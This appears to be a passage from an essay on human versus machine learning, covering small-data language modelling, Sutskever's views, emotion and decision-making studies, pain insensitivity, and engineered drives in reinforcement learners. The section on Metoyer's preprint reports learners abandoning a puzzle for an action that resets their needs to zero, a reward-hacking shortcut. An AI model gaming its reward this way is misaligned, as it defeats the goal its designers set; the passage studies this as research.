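Knowledge of the world is harder to get from so few words. People seldom mention that a dropped cup falls, but a child can learn it by dropping one. In one of the tests, a model must choose between sentences on the basis of everyday facts, again with a 50% chance of guessing right. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score in the 2026 main track was 59.54% at the time of writing.

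Pictures have helped little so far, which suggests that the lack of sight is not the main problem. No entry that combined text and images beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only such entry in 2025 also fell short. However, the competition supplied captioned pictures, which are very different from a child's view of its own hands at work. Charpentier and colleagues also acknowledge that the way they supplied the images may have held entrants back.

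In 2024, *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, by Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, used images much closer to a child's experience. They trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. The network had no built-in knowledge of language and learned to match each frame with the words people were saying at the time. When it had to pick which of four pictures matched a word, such as "ball", it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored about 67%.

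A general-purpose network can learn the meanings of some words from a small sample of what one child saw and heard. But the researchers gave it written transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound. Matching 22 nouns to pictures is also a small part of learning a language, and the network did much less well with pictures of objects from outside the child's own video.

The sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. The linguist Noam Chomsky inferred that children are born with constraints specific to language, which he called universal grammar. Language models have no obvious built-in constraints of that kind. If one learned grammar as well as a child does from the same input, Chomsky's inference would fail.

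According to a review by Bazin and colleagues, models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of language still generally fall short of people on tests of grammar. Making the text more like what children hear had mixed effects, and the 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word track used no speech addressed to children. Bazin and colleagues also object that a model making ten passes through 100 million words gets a billion words of exposure, while a child hears each sentence once. And people can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version beside it. These differences make the best scores look more childlike than they are. But they don't show that children's advantage comes from inborn grammar, since children can also learn from faces, voices and objects.

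Some recent entries are harder to interpret because they got help from larger models. *Qwenfant* (2026), which ranked first in the multilingual track when its developers submitted it, learned from text that a large pretrained model had summarised or translated. This text, a larger network and a character-level vocabulary together raised its score 11 points above the baseline. The training text stayed within the limit, but the model that prepared it had learned from far more text.

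The most reliable improvements have come from changing the learner. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first competition, credits most of the consistent gains to network design, training objectives, careful text preparation and tuning. For example, one successful method in 2025 hid words for the model to guess and concentrated on those it found hardest. Ordering the text from simple to complex, as in a child's education, has been popular but has seldom helped much. A learner has its design before it sees any data, so the gains from better design support the idea that a learner's starting point matters. They also show that small research teams can improve that starting point without copying a brain. Progress is uneven, though, and in 2025 none of the new entries in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winning design on language tasks.

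Large models also look much more sample-efficient than small ones because, once trained, they can often pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on about as many words as a child encounters could not do this dependably, and they cite research that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A large model may therefore learn a new task quickly because it has already learned many others from a huge amount of text, and something similar could be true of people.

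### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, suggested using the age of a skill to distinguish inherited knowledge from a better way of learning. If people are good at something that mattered to their ancestors for millions of years, such as seeing or moving, evolution may have given them a powerful prior for it. If they also learn quickly and reliably in a field that hardly existed until recently, they may simply have a better way of learning. He thought mathematics and coding were evidence that they do. He agreed that today's models exceed the average person at both, but his claim was about how well people learn.

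Sutskever, crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, said that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Our ancestors didn't drive cars, so this looks like fast learning of a new skill, but Sutskever allowed that vision might explain much of it. He believed that at five, when he was excited about cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his life in his parents' house and had seen little variety.

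He also proposed that during the ten hours the learner relies on a value function, an estimate of how well things are going, and so does not have to wait for a grade. Someone who takes a corner too wide feels at once that it went badly and corrects the next one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, by contrast, a model may take many thousands of steps before it receives a single grade for the result.

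But the ten hours are only the last part of a driver's education. A 17-year-old has spent years judging distances, dodging people in corridors and perhaps riding a bicycle. They can read road signs, and can guess that a child chasing a ball won't stop at the kerb. In the car, they mostly have to learn to use the controls, follow the rules and judge the size and speed of the vehicle. They should therefore be compared with a machine that already has broad training when it starts learning to drive. Even then, the speed at which they learn to drive doesn't show how much of their earlier preparation was inborn.

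Mathematics and coding are better examples for Sutskever, because they have less to do with sight and movement. They too may reuse older abilities, since both depend on language and, if Spelke is right, infants already have some grasp of number and space. The choice of examples is also biased, because people invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to learn, and dropped many versions that proved too awkward. We should expect the skills that survived to suit human minds, whether or not those minds are good at learning in general.

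In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much people rely on what they already know when they play a video game. They designed a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, collects a key and avoids spikes and monsters. They then removed familiar cues. Some versions replaced the recognisable pictures with plain coloured blocks, while others disguised which parts of the screen were objects or made things that behaved alike look different. Removing cues raised the time people needed from about two minutes to more than twenty. Knowing what a key is for mattered less than more general expectations, such as that objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

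Video games are as recent as coding, yet most of the players' speed came from knowledge they already had. This is a reason not to treat fast learning of a new skill as proof of a better general method. But the players were adults, so the experiment can't show whether they were born with this prior knowledge or learned it in childhood.

People's success with the disguised game also gives Sutskever some support. They solved it in twenty minutes after losing most of their advantages, whereas a reinforcement learning program with a reward for curiosity needed millions of actions to solve even the original version. That program is now old, and AI systems have since become much better at unfamiliar games, including those in a test called ARC-AGI-3. Still, people's success suggests that they had a good way of exploring and learning as well as knowledge of keys and ladders.

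If people do have a better general method of learning, they probably inherited that too. Sutskever suspects that emotions wired in by evolution shape the human value function, so his explanation for the young driver's quick progress also depends on innate structure. Copying a separate prior for each kind of thing could take engineers a lot of work, while one general method might be short enough to find and use everywhere. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks aren't an example of an inherited general method, since they inherited skill but didn't learn any faster afterwards.

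Sutskever thinks engineers can find such a method, because people are proof that one exists. He added that human neurons might do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to reproduce. He declined to describe the principle he had in mind, so nobody outside his company can test it yet.

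## What drives, pain and pleasure do for human learning and choice

In everyday use, "pain" and "pleasure" refer to several different things, including the sense of how things are going that Sutskever says learner drivers have. A machine might have some of these without the others.

### What happens at a hot stove

When a toddler touches a hot stove, nerve endings in the skin detect the heat and signal damage, and a reflex pulls the hand back. This process, called nociception, can happen without felt pain, as in a patient under general anaesthetic. A negative *reward signal* marks the outcome as bad.

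The next day the child sees the stove glowing. Nothing hurts yet, but the child expects that going closer will lead to something bad. A *value function* produces that expectation. Fear, an *emotion*, is a wider change in brain and body, in which the heart speeds up, attention fixes on the stove and the muscles get ready to move away. The *felt state* is what the burn or the fear is like for the child.

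A standard method in reinforcement learning, temporal-difference learning, uses rewards to build up a value function. The learner compares its estimate of how well things will go with what it finds a moment later:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the estimated value of a situation, r is the reward received in between, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and the learner adjusts V(now) by a fraction of δ.

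Suppose a burn counts as −10, every estimate starts at zero, γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and the learner moves its estimate by half of δ each time. After one burn, the value of having a hand on the stove falls to −5. The next time the child reaches out, moving from reaching to touching gives a δ of −5 before any new burn, so the value of reaching falls to −2.5. With repetition, earlier cues also take on negative values, until the sight of the glow is enough to warn the child. A real toddler seldom needs a second burn, so people must use more than this rule to learn. The formula has no term for feeling, and a program can use it whether or not the program feels anything.

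### Byrnes's two-part brain

A programmer decides that a burn counts as −10 in a program, but evolution has to set such values in advance for an animal. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes where the brain keeps these values, dividing it into a "Learning Subsystem" and a "Steering Subsystem".

Byrnes estimates that the learning part, which includes the cortex and the striatum, takes up more than 90% of the brain. Its general layout is inborn, but he thinks its connections start out more or less random and become useful only through experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and its circuits come from the genome. It supplies the basic rewards that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. It can also produce behaviour by itself. For example, a mouse runs from a dark shape expanding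 overhead, which is often a swooping bird, and its brainstem seems to have a circuit for this that requires no learning.

On this account, much the same learning system can produce very different animals. One learning program can become good at chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. Similarly, a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, and a person's might reward gaining respect. Byrnes calls this example oversimplified, but it shows how a small inherited part of the brain could direct a large learned part. This would also be consistent with Zador's genomic bottleneck, since the genome would need to specify the rewards and the learning method, but not what the animal ends up knowing.

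Two facts about brains fit the division. Atlases of brain cells have found the greatest variety of cell types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, as expected if those regions hold many special-purpose circuits. The telencephalon, which roughly matches the learning part, makes up 87% of the human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 22% of a frog's. Neither fact shows that the cortex starts with no built-in knowledge. If newborns can see a partly hidden rod as one object, Byrnes has to attribute this to the cortex's inborn layout, very fast learning, or the brainstem's cruder visual system.

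### From a simple signal to a complex motive

Hunger is easy to fit into this picture, but resentment is harder. Someone who hears that their speech was dull may feel angry, but the genome cannot directly link that remark to anger, because the listener had to learn the language and the cells that store its meaning differ from one brain to another. Byrnes regards this as a form of the symbol grounding problem, in which the steering part has to determine what the learned patterns in the cortex represent.

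His solution begins with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to simple cues, such as the rough outline of a face. When a detector fires, it draws the baby's attention to the face and speeds up learning at that moment. The amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, uses the firing as a training signal to learn which patterns in the cortex go with it. After enough training, the learned pattern can trigger the inborn reaction without the original cue. Thinking about an absent friend could then have some of the effect that seeing a face once had, and the friend's good opinion could become rewarding in itself.

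Separate lines of research support several of these ingredients, but nobody has shown that they combine in this way to produce guilt or a sense of fairness. Byrnes calls the account a sketch. In an earlier essay, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he said he meant to point to the kinds of algorithms researchers should look for, rather than describe the real ones completely. Some social reactions may not need their own circuit. For example, a baby might become wary of strangers just by learning that people, unlike furniture, move unpredictably.

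### How many basic emotions?

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp gave a more definite list of what evolution supplied, with seven emotional systems that he thought all mammals share: SEEKING (the urge to explore and pursue things), RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC (distress at separation, which he also called GRIEF) and PLAY. He capitalized the names to show that he meant particular brain systems, not everything the everyday words cover.

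Much of Panksepp's evidence came from electrically stimulating sites deep in animals' brains. Depending on the site, the current makes an animal attack or flee, and animals will work to switch some of these currents on and others off. He also found that young rats still play after losing their cortex, so the basic urge to play must come from lower in the brain.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain constructs fear or anger from more general ingredients, such as pleasant or unpleasant feeling and bodily arousal, using concepts that people learn from their culture. She rejects the idea that each emotion has its own inborn circuit. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studies threat, accepts that animals inherit circuits for defending themselves, but thinks the conscious feeling of fear depends on further processes in the cortex, which would mean that a rat's flight doesn't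 show what the rat feels.

Someone trying to copy human motivation would need to understand a handful of inherited systems if Panksepp is right. If Barrett is right, there is less inherited machinery to understand, but a person's emotions also depend on years of life among other people. Neither theory covers how much these systems contribute to intelligence. The main evidence on that comes from people who have lost one of them or never had it.

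### Good test scores and bad decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes a typical patient, E.V.R. He had a perfect score on a test of sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning, and his working memory seemed normal. When the researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, he solved them about as well as other people did. But in his own life he repeatedly made decisions that harmed him and failed to learn from them.

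The researchers wanted a laboratory task that would reveal this difficulty, so they invented a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. A player gets $2,000 in play money and chooses cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The player doesn't know the pattern of losses or that the game will end after 100 cards. The first ten cards in each deck give these results:

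| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Forty-four healthy people played, along with E.V.R., six similar patients and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, were drawn at first to A and B, and then moved to C and D. Those with damage elsewhere did just as well. E.V.R. and the similar patients kept going back to A and B. Healthy players improved when they repeated the game, but E.V.R. did no better in three further attempts, the last six months later.

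The patients may have been unable to resist large wins, or losses may not have bothered them. Bechara and colleagues tested both explanations with a version of the task in which the punishment came immediately and the reward later. The patients now responded more to the immediate punishment than to the later reward. The researchers concluded that the patients were guided by immediate outcomes and were insensitive to future ones, good or bad.

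Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis*. When someone considers an option, past experience with similar options triggers a bodily reaction, or the brain's imitation of one, that marks the option as good or bad. These markers work somewhat like a value function in reinforcement learning.

In a 1997 experiment, the group measured tiny changes in sweating during the game. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) reports that healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could say which were bad. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and a clear understanding by about the 80th. The patients reacted after wins and losses but did not sweat in advance. Several patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

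This last result is the experiment's strongest support for Damasio's general idea. The patients had something like a reward signal, and some of them had the right beliefs, but they seem to have lacked a forecast of good and bad that could influence their next choice.

### What the players knew

A later study cast doubt on the claim that healthy players chose well before they knew why. The 1997 researchers had asked players only what they knew and how they felt about the game, and people often leave things out when they answer such broad questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate what it paid and name the one deck they would keep. They answered after the first 20 cards and then after every ten.

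At every stage, most students could identify one of the decks that had paid best so far. Their answers were usually better than their choices, perhaps because some were still exploring. So no unconscious signal is needed to explain why they chose well, though Maia and McClelland did not claim to have ruled one out. Fernie and Tunney also measured sweating in a later experiment, reported in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013), and found that players' learning followed what they knew about the decks rather than differences in their bodily reactions.

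Another possible explanation for the sweating is that people are reacting to how much is at stake, whether or not the choice is a good one. In the original game, the bad decks are also riskier, with larger swings between winning and losing. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment in which the good decks had the larger swings, and people sweated more before choosing those.

Maia and McClelland also proposed a simpler explanation, that the patients may have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. Deck B begins with eight cards that win $100 and lose nothing, so a player learns to like it before the $1,250 loss arrives. In support, Maia and McClelland cite work by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah, who rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with the same kind of damage then did about as well as healthy people.

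In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues said the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps turn knowledge into action, and had never depended on players being ignorant of the decks. They pointed out that many of these patients do very well at the card-sorting test, which also requires people to give up a rule that used to work. They added that giving up an old choice requires a "stop" signal, which is itself emotional. The card-sorting point is fair, but the second is less convincing, because if any signal that changes someone's behaviour counts as emotional, it's hard to see what result could refute the hypothesis.

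Healthy players are also less far-sighted than the original account implied. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted how often the students chose each deck. Those who answered the original broad questions chose deck B 27 times out of 100 on average, about as often as either of the good decks, but chose deck A only 14 times. A and B lose the same amount, so the students probably preferred B to A because it wins more often.

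For machines, the most important part of Damasio's hypothesis is the role it gives the body. If a decision needs a real change in the heart or the skin, a program without a body lacks something that people use. But Damasio himself accepted that the brain can imitate the bodily change without producing it, so even if he is right that choices need a mark of good or bad, the mark doesn't have to travel through a body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review of the research, goes further and rejects the idea that bodily reactions play an important part in producing emotions.

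### People born without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. Their condition shows what pain contributes from birth, and it gives a cleaner comparison than brain damage does. In one form, both copies of the gene SCN9A fail. According to *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease*, this gene codes for a channel that sensory nerves need to start and pass on pain signals.

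People born unable to feel pain can injure themselves severely. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: Novel SCN9A Missense and In-Frame Deletion Mutations* describes three sisters aged 15, five and three who had burns, broken bones and missing toes, and had bitten off the tips of their tongues. One had a broken shin that was found only because she was limping. All three had normal intelligence. In *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain*, Akhaddar and Malih (2014) describe a 13-year-old boy who had lost parts of a finger and a foot but whose mental development was normal.

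Some people who cannot feel pain have an intellectual disability. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists it among the features of the wider group of conditions. Early descriptions linked the disability to a form in which people also cannot sweat, and researchers later traced that form to a different gene, NTRK1. That gene codes for a receptor for nerve growth factor, which some nerve cells need to survive. The gene's wider effects are a more likely cause of the disability than the lack of pain, because the three sisters could not feel pain either and did not have the disability.

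These are a few short case reports, and a doctor's note that a child has normal intelligence is much less informative than test scores. The children also had touch, hunger, fear and families who tried to protect them. With those reservations, the cases support Sutherland's claim, which Dreyfus disputed, that avoiding pain is "parochial". Pain seems essential for keeping a human body intact but not for learning to talk, reason or understand other people.

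They also show why knowledge is a poor substitute for pain. A child who can't feel pain can learn that stoves burn, but would have to remember it every time. Pain interrupts whatever someone is doing, and it makes them take the weight off a sprained ankle without thinking. Constant supervision can partly make up for the lack of pain. Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues (2024), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain: A Case Study of a Rare Genetic Disorder*, note that people with the condition can live longer with careful medical attention.

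*Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who had never felt ordinary pain but, after giving birth, developed symptoms that she readily called pain. Her nervous system could produce the feeling of pain even though she had lacked nociception, the usual signals from injured tissue, all her life.

### Sutskever on emotion

Sutskever told Patel about a patient like Damasio's, a man he remembered reading about who lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions modulate the human value function in some important way "hardcoded by evolution", and that people may need this to be effective in the world.

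He had good reason to say "maybe". He told the story from memory and did not name the patient. The patients in the gambling studies still reacted to wins and losses, so they had not lost all emotion. Frontal lobe injuries also impair some kinds of thinking. In 1994 Bechara and colleagues considered whether their patients' ideas about the future faded before they could reason with them. Early results favoured the explanation that these ideas lacked a mark of good or bad, but also allowed for a combination of the two. People with damage to another frontal region, which is important for working memory, also do badly at the gambling task.

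Emotion can also make decisions worse. According to the 2005 reply, patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people in certain tasks. Sutskever gave the example of hunger, which guides people badly when food is plentiful. He thought emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, and he suggested that researchers might be able to map them out in a form people could understand. If he is right, this weakens the case for a lasting human edge, because a simple mechanism should be easier to copy.

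Sutskever also thought that a learner could do without a value function, "just more slowly". In chess, losing a piece is a sign that an earlier move was bad. A program that ignores this sign can still learn from the final result, but it needs more games to find out which moves were bad. A program can play those extra games quickly, but a child who had to learn about stoves, stairs and traffic only from how their life turned out would not live long enough to use what they learned. For machines, the delay mostly adds expense, so it supports the claim that copying people is expensive rather than impossible.

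Pretraining might supply some of the missing value function. People often write about what went wrong and what someone should have done, and a model that learns to predict those remarks may learn to make similar judgments. Sutskever agreed with Patel that this could happen but didn't think it was certain.

### Which values a learner needs

The people who stress drives are right to the extent that a learner needs some measure of better and worse, though it can do without a value function. Without any reward, a trial-and-error learner has no basis for repeating one action rather than another. Pretraining also relies on such a measure, since it adjusts the model to make its predictions less wrong.

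However, this leaves open what the measure has to be. Byrnes thinks any general intelligence probably needs curiosity and perhaps an inborn pull towards people and language, though even these may matter only early in learning. He doesn't count hunger, pain, the fear of spiders or any of the social instincts among the necessary drives. He points out that some people with very unusual social drives are still generally intelligent, including people with psychopathic traits and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala. Programmers can also invent drives that no animal has, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance.

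People born without pain fit this division well. But they, like people who feel no guilt, lack only one or a few human drives. Someone without pain still gets hungry, and someone without guilt may still want to be admired. These cases show that particular drives are dispensable, but not whether a learner could replace the whole human set with something else. Only experiments with artificial learners can test that, because nobody grows up without any human drives.

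## Building drives and pain into machines

Programmers have long given artificial learners simple versions of hunger, thirst and pain. Most of these drives take a few lines of arithmetic, yet they change what a machine learns, much as hunger changes what an animal learns. Critics think the drives are empty because the machine has nothing at stake.

### Hunger as a distance

A fixed reward for eating is a poor model of hunger, because food is worth a lot to a starving rat and little to a full one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed calculating the reward from the state of the body instead. For each thing the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature, there is an ideal level, or set point. The drive, D, is the distance between the body's present state and its set point, and the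 reward is however much an outcome reduces that distance:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal adds 3. If an animal is at level 4, the meal cuts its distance to the set point from 6 to 3, so the reward is +3. If the animal is at level 9, the meal takes it to 12, so the distance grows from 1 to 2 and the reward is −1. The learner therefore needs no separate rule about when to stop eating.

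With plain distance, the meal earns +3 at level 4 and also at level 6, although real rats work harder for food the hungrier they are. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the drive grow faster than the shortage, and combined several needs in one formula:

D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of one need, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m control the shape of the curve. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortage. The reward for the meal is therefore 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4 but only 16 − 1 = 15 at level 6. If the animal at level 6 is also 5 units short of water, the reward falls to about 4.7, because thirst makes up most of the drive. Real needs compete in a similar way; hunger, for example, suppresses sexual behaviour.

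Keramati and Gutkin proved that a learner that maximises these rewards also minimises its total distance from the set point over time, as long as it gives later rewards and later distances less weight. Without that discount, the total reward would depend only on where the learner starts and ends. An animal that goes from level 4 to level 10 would get a total of +6 even if it nearly starved on the way, because falling to 1 gives −3 and recovering to 10 gives +9. With discounting, the animal gets more reward if it recovers early.

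Such a learner can also act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received a cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the temperature drop shrank as the animals learned to counteract it in advance. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated learner developed the same response.

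An animal can't wait for digestion to find out how much a meal will benefit it, so according to the theory, it estimates the benefit from taste. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no calories. Any drive that depends on an estimate can be fooled, including a machine's.

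### The best reward for a limited learner

Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, so it may seem odd that animals want food, warmth and sex rather than offspring as such. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, offered an explanation that applies to machines too. They separated the reward that a learner receives from the fitness by which evolution, or a designer, judges its whole life. The best reward, r*, is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

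r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of a particular learner using a candidate reward in an environment drawn from some range, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over environments. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem, as in Sorg's dissertation *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011). Fitness itself could serve as the reward, but it need not be the best one for a learner with limited time and ability.

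Singh and colleagues showed this with a simulated creature on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was in one corner and water in another. The creature gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry, and no points for drinking. But it could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over a life of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the creature only for not being hungry worked very badly. The best function gave it −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because when being free of thirst was too rewarding, the creature avoided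 thirst but ate too little.

An animal would learn even less from a wish for offspring than from a reward for food alone, because it may reproduce only a few times, long after most of the choices that made reproduction possible. Hunger can provide feedback after a single meal. Singh, Lewis and Barto, with Jonathan Sorg, extended the argument to curiosity in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new place rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned that it leads to food. Singh and colleagues concluded that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals survive and reproduce.

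These results support the idea that inherited drives matter, since a well-chosen reward made a large difference to a simple learner. But the researchers found the thirst penalty by automatic search, without copying biology. Their world was tiny, though, so they could try every reward on their list. A search for drives that would help a machine through a human life would be far larger.

### A need with a reset button

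In the preprint *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) also searched for useful drives and then gave the learner a way to cheat. The tasks were small puzzles, such as finding a key to unlock a door. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the learner could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door. Metoyer tested 240 candidates on two puzzles. The selected reward helped on both, and on a third puzzle not used in the search.

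The general drives found by the search helped on that third puzzle, but less than a reward designed by hand for the task. The hand-made reward was specifically for picking up keys and opening the locked door. All 20 learners that used it solved the puzzle, compared with four of the 20 that used the searched drives.

Metoyer then retrained the learner on one of the original puzzles with an extra action that set all its needs to zero, which earned the same reward as satisfying them. The average success rate during training fell from 83% to 14%, below that of a learner with no added drives. In an earlier study with a hand-designed reward, Metoyer's learners had also given up the puzzle for such an action, even though solving the puzzle would have earned them more. Addictive drugs similarly give people the reward without the benefit.

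An engineer who copies a drive therefore also has to protect it from shortcuts. Animals are not fully protected either, since they like saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy. But evolution has had a long time to remove the shortcuts they met most often, while an engineer has to foresee them or find them by testing.

### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) includes built-in drives in a design for a whole mind. A module called the intrinsic cost would measure how uncomfortable the machine's present state is. The designers would fix this module in advance, and it could represent pain, hunger or a low battery. It could also make some things pleasant, such as standing upright or being near people.

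A second module, the critic, would learn to predict future discomfort. To choose an action, the machine would use its model of the world to simulate the results of several plans and pick the one with the lowest predicted cost. The intrinsic cost resembles the steering part of the brain in Byrnes's account, and the critic acts as a value function.

LeCun's design reproduces the division between inborn and learned evaluation, but doesn't specify which costs to build in or how much weight to give each. The narrow range of useful thirst penalties suggests that these are the hard choices. He wanted the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the machine could not learn to value the wrong things. A fixed cost would not have stopped Metoyer's learners, because their reward formula never changed. Instead, the reset action changed the needs that the formula measured.

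### Robots that react to damage

Pain starts with nociception, and engineers have copied several parts of it. In 2016 and 2017 Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin described a robot arm with a touch-sensitive fingertip and three grades of artificial pain. The arm drew back after a light knock, then returned to its work. It pulled away faster and farther after a harder knock, and went limp after a severe one to avoid further damage.

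Other devices copy the way injured skin becomes tender. In 2018 Jung Ho Yoon and colleagues built an artificial nociceptor from a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. At first the device responded only to signals above a certain strength. After a strong signal "injured" it, that threshold fell and its responses grew stronger.

More recent electronic skins combine detection with a reflex. A group in Hong Kong described one in 2025 that turns pressure into electrical pulses, roughly as nerves do. Signals from ordinary touches go to a central processor, but when the pressure passes a danger threshold, the skin signals the motors directly to pull the limb back. Each patch of skin also sends a regular pulse while it is intact. If a cut stops the pulse, the robot can locate the damage, and its owner can replace the patch, which attaches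 with magnets.

These machines have a signal that interrupts other activity and makes them protect a damaged part, which is some of what the three sisters born without pain lacked. But a reflex alone doesn't teach anything. The toddler at the stove also learns to fear the glow, and for a machine to learn in this way, its damage signal has to serve as a reward signal for a learning algorithm. This is possible in principle, because the learning formula works with a −10 from any source.

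A robot may also need pain less than a child does. A child has to keep the same body for life, while an owner can replace a robot's skin and copy what one robot has learned about stoves to all the others.

### Machines with something to lose

In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that a machine needs something at stake. AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio asked whose goals these were. They proposed building robots from soft, sensor-filled materials, so that the robots could be hurt and would have to look after themselves. They thought such machines might come to care about what they did, cope better with unfamiliar surroundings, and show an equivalent of feeling.

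Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, define vulnerability more exactly. An agent is vulnerable if it becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens, which makes recovery harder. A robot that works normally until its battery runs out isn't vulnerable in this sense. In one of their simulations, an agent whose energy falls too low can't move and depends on a partner to feed it.

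They used such agents to study helping. In the simplest game, one agent has food and the other has none. Each has high or low energy, and high energy turns to low with a one in ten chance at every step. The agent with food can eat or pass the food across, and the game ends if either of them stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man trained the agent with food in several ways. When only its own energy mattered to it, it almost never shared. Letting it see its partner's energy made no difference. It shared regularly only when its partner's need counted as part of its own:

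D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

If it could also see its partner's energy, it learned to pass food mostly when the partner needed it.

The researchers then stopped giving the agent direct access to its partner's state. Both agents had the same fixed, inborn way of turning energy levels into outward expressions. By watching its own expressions, the agent learned what they meant and could then read its partner's. This is a small answer to Byrnes's problem of how an inborn drive can attach to something the learner has to work out. But the researchers wrote the sharing term into the formula by hand, so the experiment shows what concern for others can do without explaining how it might arise.

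The food game is also evidence that a drive can work without real vulnerability, since all that happened to its agents was that numbers changed. Man and Damasio could reply that a robot whose body can tear will face dangers that no programmer thought to simulate. That is a good reason to expect such a robot to learn different things, but simulated needs can still be useful.

### Whether an engineered drive is empty

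Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, argues that a natural species' survival needs are both the proper measure of its intelligence and the strongest influence on it. Evolution does not shape artificial systems, so engineers would have to supply an equivalent by representing it explicitly or replicating it. Deery thinks it is unclear how to do either, and concludes that we cannot currently build systems that are intelligent in anything like the way animals are.

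That conclusion covers only current machines, and a machine could be intelligent in some way unlike an animal's. The homeostatic learners also suggest how an engineer might begin. Singh and colleagues used a fitness score to choose a creature's drives, which is a crude equivalent of what Deery asks for. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to nature by simulating birth and death and letting the agents' rewards evolve. When food was sparse and occasionally moved, the agents evolved smaller rewards for moving about, and when food was too plentiful, evolution stopped. These creatures are far simpler than insects, so Deery could fairly say that nobody has supplied an equivalent for anything like human needs, but doing so now looks mostly like a problem of scale.

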